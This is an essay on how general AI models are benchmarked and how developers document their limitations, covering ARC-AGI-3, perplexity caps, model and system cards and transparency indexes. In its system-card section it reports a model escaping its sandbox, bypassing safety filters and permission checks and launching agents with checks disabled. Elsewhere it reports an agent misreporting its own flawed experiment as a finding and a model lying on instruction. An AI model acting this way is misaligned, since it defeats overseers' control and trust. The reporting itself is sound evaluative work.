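The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The player enters a small game without instructions and must find out by trial and error what each action does and how to win. The score compares how many actions the player took with how many people needed, so a program gains little by trying everything. People could solve all the games, and the leading models scored under 1%.

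Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model's score as 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation added that it had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Latent Space reported that one of OpenAI's leaders had used the launch to say that AGI was here. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result ARC Prize verified.

That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. With the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

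Even 70.3% is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen, because the games were meant to be unfamiliar and the best models could hardly play them in March. But changing the setup raised the score by about 30 points, more than enough to reverse the order of the two models. Adapting the setup is legitimate, since a customer can also write software to suit a model. But the model and that software achieved the 100% together, so a customer who uses the model differently shouldn't expect the same score.

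Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had doubts about earlier ARC tests, expecting companies to chase the scores and the press to amplify them, as happens with other benchmarks. OpenAI's launch page fits that prediction. The researchers also quote a standard proposed by François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, that AGI will have arrived once nobody can make benchmarks that are easy for people and impossible for AI. No single score can meet that standard, because people would have to keep trying to build such tests and failing, and it isn't obvious how long they should try before giving up.

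### A general index and real work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it relies on item response theory, a method that also lets exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. In a simple version, each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score of m on b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

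A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above that difficulty should score about 73%. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so a model can receive an index value without being tested on every benchmark.

The formula gives each model a single ability value, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weaker in programming gets a value in between, as does a model with the opposite strengths. Lee looks at the two skills separately in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A software company that relied on the overall index would have chosen the weaker model for its work.

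According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as staff do. Graders marked the results by hand against Epoch AI's standards for its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65% in this first round, in October.

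*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied at the top of the general index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

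A model can score 65% without having done two-thirds of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who missed the mistake would have published a false result. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic when asked for one in Epoch AI's style, despite having many examples to follow.

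The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The sample is also small. With 11 tasks, going from 0% to 100% on one would raise a model's average by nine points. If the November round was about the same size, a 17-point gap must come from at least two tasks, but tasks drawn from another organisation's work could easily favour the other model.

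Even so, the index did not show the gap, so a manager choosing between the two leading models would have learned almost nothing from it. It would probably be better at distinguishing a 2024 model from a 2026 one, and people who track the pace of progress need something like it.

A developer can also summarise a model's breadth without estimating a general ability. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, which stronger models have since replaced. This single number covers many kinds of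 work, but it is calculated only from task results and requires no theory of intelligence.

An overall score depends on which tasks go into it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most and left out others such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks. Both results may be right, because the two sets of tasks differ. A developer that publishes an overall score should therefore also list the tasks and how much each one counts.

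### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not require a list of jobs (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki reasoned that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, so developers should track how well their models predict.

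The calculation starts with a text that the model has not seen. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. If it gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

- loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N
- perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures this uncertainty as a loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that the models gave to the correct fragment rose from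 37% to 47%.

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity, along with other measures, to set common limits. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

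Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss, and therefore roughly the same perplexity, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

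Kaplan also worries about how companies would respond to a limit. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, or spend the time finding better training methods. A limit on how low loss can go is easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, so it stays within every limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

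Perplexity seems to leave out much of the improvement in models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved on Epoch AI's index about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, but Ivanov says it is far from certain that they do.

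Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems. Larsen and colleagues list four caveats from the essay, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the gap between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on. They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party administers it, and they think that party could easily build a shared set of test data. Each company now measures its loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement and the two companies' figures are not comparable.

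Perplexity is a precise result on one task, predicting text, so Gebru and Mitchell's complaint that nobody can check a general claim does not apply to it. Treating the number as a measure of intelligence is a problem of construct validity. Perplexity could still help developers decide whether to continue training, since the finished model does not yet exist and nobody can test it on a job. But a hospital that wants reliable transcripts cannot learn from a loss of 0.76 how many sentences the model will invent.

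### What remains of the two demands

The demand to build only for particular tasks has held up less well since 2022. No one would train a separate model for each project in the Remote Labor Index, and general models already complete a growing share of those projects. The demand still makes sense where a job is stable and mistakes can do serious harm, as in breast screening. It also makes sense for languages that large companies serve badly, whose speakers may collect better data. These are good reasons to fund specialised systems, but not reasons for scientists to stop building general ones.

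Gebru's safety argument also applies more to products than to models. A company can put a general model in a product that accepts only recordings of consultations and returns only transcripts. Evaluators can test that product much as they would test a specialised one, and retest it whenever the developer changes the model. An open-ended chatbot has no such limits, so its developer can't test it on every use. Gebru is right that this makes it harder to call safe.

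The demand to evaluate on tasks has held up much better, although it has to change for general models. A developer can't publish a complete list of what a general model does, but it can draw a sample from a defined body of work, explain how it chose the sample, name the setup, and replace items as they leak or become too easy. It should also test every use it advertises, and unadvertised uses where a failure would do serious harm. Companies can do this for general models when they want to. For example, OpenAI publishes its research agents' success rates by type of task.

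## How developers document what a model cannot do

A developer that has tested its model on tasks still has to tell people the results. Gebru and Mitchell had worked on this problem for years before their Post article, and each led a team that proposed a standard document. The long reports that companies now publish with new models grew out of one of those proposals.

### Datasheets for datasets

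Gebru, a former circuit designer, explained in an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that students learn about electronic components as ideal parts that always work. Real components do not always work, so engineers look up a component's datasheet, where the manufacturer gives test results and recommended uses. The manufacturer might approve a part for railways but rule it out for life-support machines. AI developers had nothing similar, so Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that people who create a dataset should publish a datasheet with it.

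A dataset's creators answer seven groups of questions: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled the data, what people should and should not use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. For example, they explain whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, how they checked that the sample is representative. A team that wants to train a face-recognition program for a whole country can then find out that most of the photographs came from one city.

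Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them over the other sections. They also reworded questions that a team could answer with just yes or no.

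The comparison with electronics is weak on testing. Component manufacturers follow international testing standards, so engineers can compare two capacitors from their datasheets. Dataset creators have a list of questions but no agreed tests, and Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell told the senators that Google's promotions and raises pushed staff to "launch" things, and that thinking ahead about harm was hard to fit into this. Mitchell therefore looked for a way to turn good practice into something that staff could launch. The result was the model card, a document of one or two pages that a developer releases with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, with Gebru among the co-authors, proposed nine sections:

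| Section | What the developer writes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version and type, and where to send questions | Whether the card is about the version they plan to use |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Whether their own use is among them |
| Factors | The groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change the results, and which of these the developer tested | Which likely problems nobody has tested |
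| Metrics | The measures and cut-offs, the reasons for choosing them, and the method for estimating uncertainty | Whether the measures count the errors that matter to them |
| Evaluation data | The test sets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developer prepared them | Whether the tests resemble their own conditions |
| Training data | The same details if possible, and otherwise at least the mix of groups in the data | Which groups the model has seen little of |
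| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals | Who gets the worst results |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms, and steps taken against them | Whether the developer considered the people affected |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and further advice | What to test before relying on the model |

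Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include finding the smiling pictures in a collection and describing photographs to blind people. The card lists emotion detection as out of scope because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. It also records that the developers expected skin type, lighting and the camera to affect the results, but could test only the effects of age and gender because the dataset had no labels for the rest.

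The results show why the card should include results for combinations of factors, such as age and gender. When the program reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than when it reported one on someone from another group. An average for all men, or for all older people, would have partly hidden this. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so neither total showed how the company treated Black women.

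A second card covers a program that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card for the first version would have seriously misled somebody using the fifth, so developers need to write a new card for each release. Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed the program, kept the training data private, and the card gives only the sort of websites the comments came from and the labellers' definition of "toxic".

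Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card's quality depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they doubt that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards. Treating cards as something to launch has a related weakness, because a company can reward staff for publishing a card whether or not it is frank. By 2022 Gebru had become pessimistic, and she told The Markup that a company would not hire five people instead of one, or spend three years on a product instead of a month, just to document it properly. Managers also had a reason not to look for problems, since they would have to fix whatever their staff found. Gebru concluded that documentation needed to be backed by regulation.

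### Finding limitations before release

Developers can document only the failures they have looked for. Mitchell's chart of users and other affected people can help them decide where to look. It has a column for each group, with one row for the contexts the developer planned for and another for unintended contexts, where the results are unpredictable. A last row, for out-of-scope contexts, has the single entry "System won't work" across all the columns.

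For the smile detector, the intended users in a planned context might be young people sorting their holiday photographs. An older man sorting his own is easy to overlook because the card was written with younger users in mind. The detector would often report smiles that aren't there in his photographs. In an unintended context, a shop manager might run the program on security footage to score how friendly the cashiers are. The cashiers could lose pay over the errors of a program they never chose to use. Using it to tell whether somebody is happy belongs in the last row.

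The developer can act on each entry before release by breaking down the results by age, testing the program on security footage, and stating on the card that it does not detect emotions. If the tests show that the program does work on security footage, the developer still has to decide whether to allow that use.

Mitchell came to this subject through an unforeseen failure in 2015, after giving an image-captioning system photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot that had wounded dozens of people. The system generated a comment about how great it was, because its training data was skewed towards cheerful remarks. Someone filling in the chart might have thought of people who photograph disasters, but only if they asked what else people put in online albums.

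The method therefore depends on the imagination of whoever fills in the cells. Gebru and colleagues concede that nobody can anticipate every use of a dataset. Nobody can anticipate every use of a general chatbot either, so its developer has to keep adding entries after release as customers report new uses.

### From model cards to system cards

Customers rarely use a model by itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs wheels and steering to go anywhere. An AI product also includes an interface, tools the model can use, filters that block dangerous requests, and standing instructions from the company. Any of these can cause or prevent a failure. A system card covers the whole product, including its intended use, the model and its data, test results and known weaknesses.

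Meta took up the idea early and published 22 system cards, written for ordinary users, on products such as the software that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more technical ones with their new models. Microsoft calls its equivalents transparency notes, and Google still publishes model cards along with separate safety documents. As Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain, the lack of a common format makes products hard to compare.

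Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose filters block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser filters. The card is over 200 pages long and reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risks, hacking, responses to harmful requests, agent safety, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests, and outside groups such as METR ran others.

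Anthropic's document has no chapter headed "limitations". It reports most weaknesses beside the tests that revealed them and repeats many in the opening summary. For example, the model is more likely than recent Claude models to say something it knows is false when a business instructs it to and the harm seems low. When answering factual questions from memory, it declines less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The filters on Fable block some harmless requests about cybersecurity because Anthropic deliberately set a wide margin. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it.

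Other weaknesses depend on the product. The model gave bad responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions. A business that connects the model to its own software, with different instructions, may not get that improvement. Readers therefore need to know which version each test used, which Anthropic states section by section. But the card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none.

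A model card's section on intended use has no real counterpart here. Anthropic refers readers to a separate policy on prohibited uses, but a clinic wondering whether to use the model for letters to patients needs to know what the model does badly. The clinic could look through the results on healthcare and on other languages, but would have to work out for itself what they imply for letters.

The length also has advantages, because outsiders can examine the methods in detail and Anthropic can correct particular statements. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for its previous models in June, Anthropic listed its corrections at the front of the document. It had labeled Fable's results as Mythos's on several charts and had named the wrong setting for Fable's best score on one benchmark.

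### What makes a limitation statement useful

Many chatbots carry a notice that they "can make mistakes". The notice would be equally true of a model that is wrong once in a million answers and one that is wrong half the time, so it doesn't help customers decide when to check. Still, a short on-screen reminder may do more good than a long report that nobody opens.

A useful limitation statement includes the task, the failure rate, the test conditions and what the user should do. It is also specific enough that someone could disprove it. The developer of a transcription product might write: "In 12 of 1,000 recorded consultations in English at two clinics, the transcript contained a sentence nobody had said. Check every drug name against the recording." If a third clinic then checked 1,000 of its own transcripts and found 50 with invented sentences, chance would be very unlikely to explain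 the difference. The developer would need to find out whether its figure was wrong or the third clinic differed in some way that mattered.

By this standard, Anthropic's remark that "output quality varies by language" is poor on its own, since a Bengali speaker cannot tell from it whether to expect trouble. Its account of the model's behaviour inside the company is much better. Monitoring caught the model getting round safety filters and faulty permission checks, and sometimes starting other agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic says such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, each of which is roughly one response from the model. But an agent may produce hundreds of responses during a long job. If a job took 200 responses and the incidents were independent, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of jobs. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught.

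In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October the research agents mentioned earlier completed, without help, about 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

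OpenAI published these figures to show how much AI speeds up its research, but they work better as a limitation statement than most warnings do. A manager who knew only the 46% figure might trust the agents too much with inference code and too little with monitoring. With the breakdown, the manager can let an agent watch a training run and have an engineer review any inference code it writes. Even for monitoring, a single success rate doesn't show whether the agent tends to miss real faults or raise false alarms, and a missed fault could waste days of computing.

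The figures also depend on which tasks the researchers give the agents. They have little reason to give an agent work they expect it to do badly, so its success rate on all their work could well be lower. As the agents improve, the researchers will probably give them harder tasks, which could keep the rate from rising. The rise from 23% to 46% may therefore understate the improvement.

A reported success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the report's success charts left out uncertain outcomes. If 45 out of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 56%, but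 the true rate could be anything from 45% to 65%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the tasks are the company's own. An outsider could still show that a similar agent does much worse on similar work, which would be a reason to question the figures. Success rates like this also go out of date quickly. A customer who relied in October on OpenAI's figure from March would have expected the agents to succeed half as often as they did. Limitation statements for AI therefore need a date and a model version, as model cards already require.

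### EvalCards

Readers need similar details to interpret benchmark scores. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviews 68 papers on how evaluations are reported and sorts the problems into three kinds: readers often cannot reproduce a result, cannot find or understand it, or have no way to challenge it. Older formats only partly solve these problems. Datasheets document data, and the original model card, which predates general chatbots, does not require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a metric and the wording of the prompts.

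An EvalCard is a short form that requires the developer to list the kinds of input and output tested, such as text or images, and every language tested. For each ability, the developer names the benchmark and metric and gives the score. The form also separates zero-shot results, in which the model is given no worked examples before it answers, from results with examples or other help. It has further fields for safety tests and for risk assessments by outsiders, including who carried them out.

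Dhar and colleagues filled in trial cards for three models from what the developers had published. On the card for OLMo 2, the mathematics score of 85.1 is listed in the column for prompts with extra help, because the model had seen eight worked examples, so readers will not mistake it for a zero-shot score. Qwen3's developer had advertised training in 119 languages, but Dhar and colleagues could identify only 63 in the benchmarks it cited. They marked whatever they could not find as "N.A.", so readers can see when a developer has omitted a safety test. All three models are now old, so the trials are better evidence of how the form works than of what developers publish today.

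Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a procedure for disputing its claims. The developer would name the team responsible, publish its criteria and deadlines for responding, and correct the card or test again if a complaint proved right. The transcription clinic could then send its 50 faulty transcripts to that team.

The EvalCards paper does not test whether readers find the cards useful, but it calls for studies that would. The trial form has no field for uncertainty, which matters when two models' scores are close, and none for intended uses or tasks the model should not do. A developer could fill in every line and still not tell a hospital when to check a transcript, so an EvalCard would have to accompany a model card's sections on intended use and caveats.

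## What developers disclose in practice and who uses it

Most developers have been free to ignore these forms, so what they publish is largely their own choice. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured those choices three times since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model that companies adapt to many uses, such as the one behind a chatbot.)

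### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks; and 36 concern what happens after release. A company earns one point per indicator for publishing the information, so a developer that reports a poor test result scores the same as one that reports a good one.

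In spring 2025 Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on their main models. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, using public documents and an AI agent that helped them search. Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company then received its draft score and could reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by nearly 10 points. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise. A company can also earn some points by admitting that it doesn't know. For example, a company that trains its model on rented computers can get the point for energy use by saying it lacks the figure and naming the firm that has it.

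### Scores from 2023 to 2025

*Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the index's first edition, which covered ten companies. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and the average rose to 58. Much of the improvement came from facts that companies published for the first time in those reports.

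In 2025 the average fell to 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, followed by two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

Most of the 17-point fall in one year came from a change in which companies the researchers scored, not from companies becoming more secretive. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only six points, from about 55 to 49. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, lowered the overall average by another eight or nine points. The remaining two or three points came from losing companies that had scored well in 2024.

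Even the six points are hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained into the model in the last stage of development.

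Some reports also changed authors. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies whose reports the researchers wrote scored about half as much as the others. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged about 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Gains of 31 points for IBM and 16 for Writer nearly offset losses at the other five, including 29 points at Meta and 14 at OpenAI.

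The average is therefore weak evidence that the typical company became less open. Facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-4 explained how its staff and software detected misuse and when they would ban a user, but its document for the later model o3 had much less about this. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published no such list for Llama 4. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

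The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

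The 2025 edition is still the latest. Wan and colleagues published it in a journal in 2026 with the same results. Its scores therefore describe models such as Claude 4 and o3, which much stronger models have since replaced. The scores also predate the penalties that the EU's AI Act introduced in August 2026.

### Capabilities, risks and limitations

Companies were much more likely to publish their models' capabilities than the risks. The table shows how many of the 13 companies met each of the 2025 indicators selected here.

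| What the company had to publish | Companies |
|---|---|
| Which uses it permits, restricts and prohibits | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| The abilities it specifically trained for | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
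| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlap with its test data | 0 |

Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release. Five other companies listed the risks they had considered but did not meet this indicator. A customer can learn from such a list that a company considered a risk such as dangerous medical advice, but not how often its model gives such advice.

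The last row matters for the capability results too, because a model can score well on a test if it has already seen the answers, as the history of SWE-bench Verified showed. Twelve companies published capability scores, and none adequately disclosed how much of the test material had been in the training data.

The 2025 edition has no separate indicator for limitations, because Wan and colleagues merged them with risks and trustworthiness. So readers can't tell from the index how many companies describe ordinary failures, such as a transcription program that invents sentences. A company could earn every point for risks by reporting tests on bias and dangerous requests, even if it never mentioned that its model performs poorly in Bengali.

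The total score is also a poor guide to how much a company discloses about risks and safeguards. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, but it met three of the five indicators on risks and four of the five on safeguards built into the model. Writer scored 72 but met only two of the five in each group. It earned many of its points by disclosing facts about computing, energy and customers, which matter for other reasons but don't help a hospital decide when to check a transcript. The separate indicators are more useful to a reader interested in limitations.

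There is little more recent evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as fairness and privacy. It added that the standardised data needed to track progress in several of these areas do not exist.

### What model cards contain

The index covers only large companies. Thousands of other developers publish models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and many add a model card. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 of these cards. About 74% had something in the training section, but only about 17% had anything on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Many of these developers were probably students and hobbyists without customers to inform about limitations, and the cards are now several years old. The figures are best read as a record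 of what people disclosed when disclosure was voluntary and unchecked.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read fewer cards more closely in *Model Cards Revisited*. They compiled 43 requirements from guidelines on ethical AI and documentation formats such as the original model card, then looked for each one in ten cards from Hugging Face. Five were a random sample of cards that earlier studies had praised, and five came from the 30 models attracting the most attention on the site in early 2025.

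Nearly all of the ten cards described intended uses, but fewer described limitations or uses to avoid. All covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results, but none explained the developers' trade-offs, such as sacrificing accuracy for privacy. Only cards from the praised group advised users on how to reduce risks, for example by testing the model on their own application first.

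Ten cards are too few for precise percentages, and half of them came from a group chosen for its quality, so a random sample of all cards would probably look worse. Still, the pattern matches the index, where every company published its permitted uses and few published their failures. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may treat cards as marketing, but this is a guess about motives, since they read the cards and did not interview developers. Some developers may instead not have run the tests that would have revealed a limitation.

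### Missing test settings

When a developer does publish a score, outsiders need to know how it ran the test before they can repeat it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked for this information in a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. (Their cards, released in June 2026, are a different project from the EvalCards form.) For most tests they looked for only two settings:

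- Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero it almost always picks the likeliest continuation, and at higher temperatures its answers vary more from one run to the next.
- The maximum number of tokens limits the length of an answer. If the limit is too low, a model may run out of room halfway through a problem that it would have solved.

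For tests of agents, Reuel and colleagues also checked for details of the software around the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Across the whole database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one required setting.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database held results from both the developer and someone else. The developers' entries included an average of 0.0% of the two basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries.

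The comparison is fairer than one between all developers and all outsiders because both sides tested the same models on the same benchmarks. But it does not show that developers ran worse tests, since a careful test can have poor documentation. The outsiders also left out about five-sixths of the same information. And 180 pairs are a tiny part of a database with nearly 50,000.

The figure also describes entries in a database, which may differ from what developers published. Volunteers and automatic programs fill the database from leaderboards, company announcements and the logs of testing software. If a company gave the temperature in an appendix and nobody copied it into the database, the setting would count as missing. Outsiders may also do better partly because their standard testing software records settings automatically.

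Another result from the same study is a reason to take this problem seriously. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation it should have, but they had imported detailed descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 had results, those with an imported description scored 93% for completeness and the others scored 11%. The 10.7% median therefore seems to show mainly that most benchmarks had no imported description. Checking the developers' original documents for the 180 pairs would show whether the 0.0% has a similar explanation.

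Missing settings matter more because organisations' scores often disagree. Of 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5% of the scale. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from the length limit, the prompts or a mistake.

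For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to compare it with. That party was usually an outsider, but the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Independent results would be especially useful on agent and general benchmarks, because companies rely heavily on those benchmarks when they argue that a model can do almost anything.

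### Why companies publish successes and withhold failures

Test results help to sell a new model. Customers, investors and journalists use them to decide which company is ahead, which is probably why 12 of the 13 companies in the index published them. A list of failures is less useful to the company that publishes it. If a developer of transcription software reports invented sentences in 12 of every 1,000 transcripts, a rival's salespeople can quote that number to hospitals without publishing their own company's rate, which may be worse.

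People who sue a developer can also use the faults it has admitted. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting a risk could expose them to lawsuits from customers harmed by that risk. But all 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data.

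In theory, buyers could get developers to publish their error rates by assuming the worst about any that stay silent. The developer with the lowest rate would publish it to avoid suspicion, the next best would have to follow, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. This works only if buyers know which figure to ask for and can trust the answer. A hospital with a purchasing department might manage that, but someone downloading a free chatbot will not.

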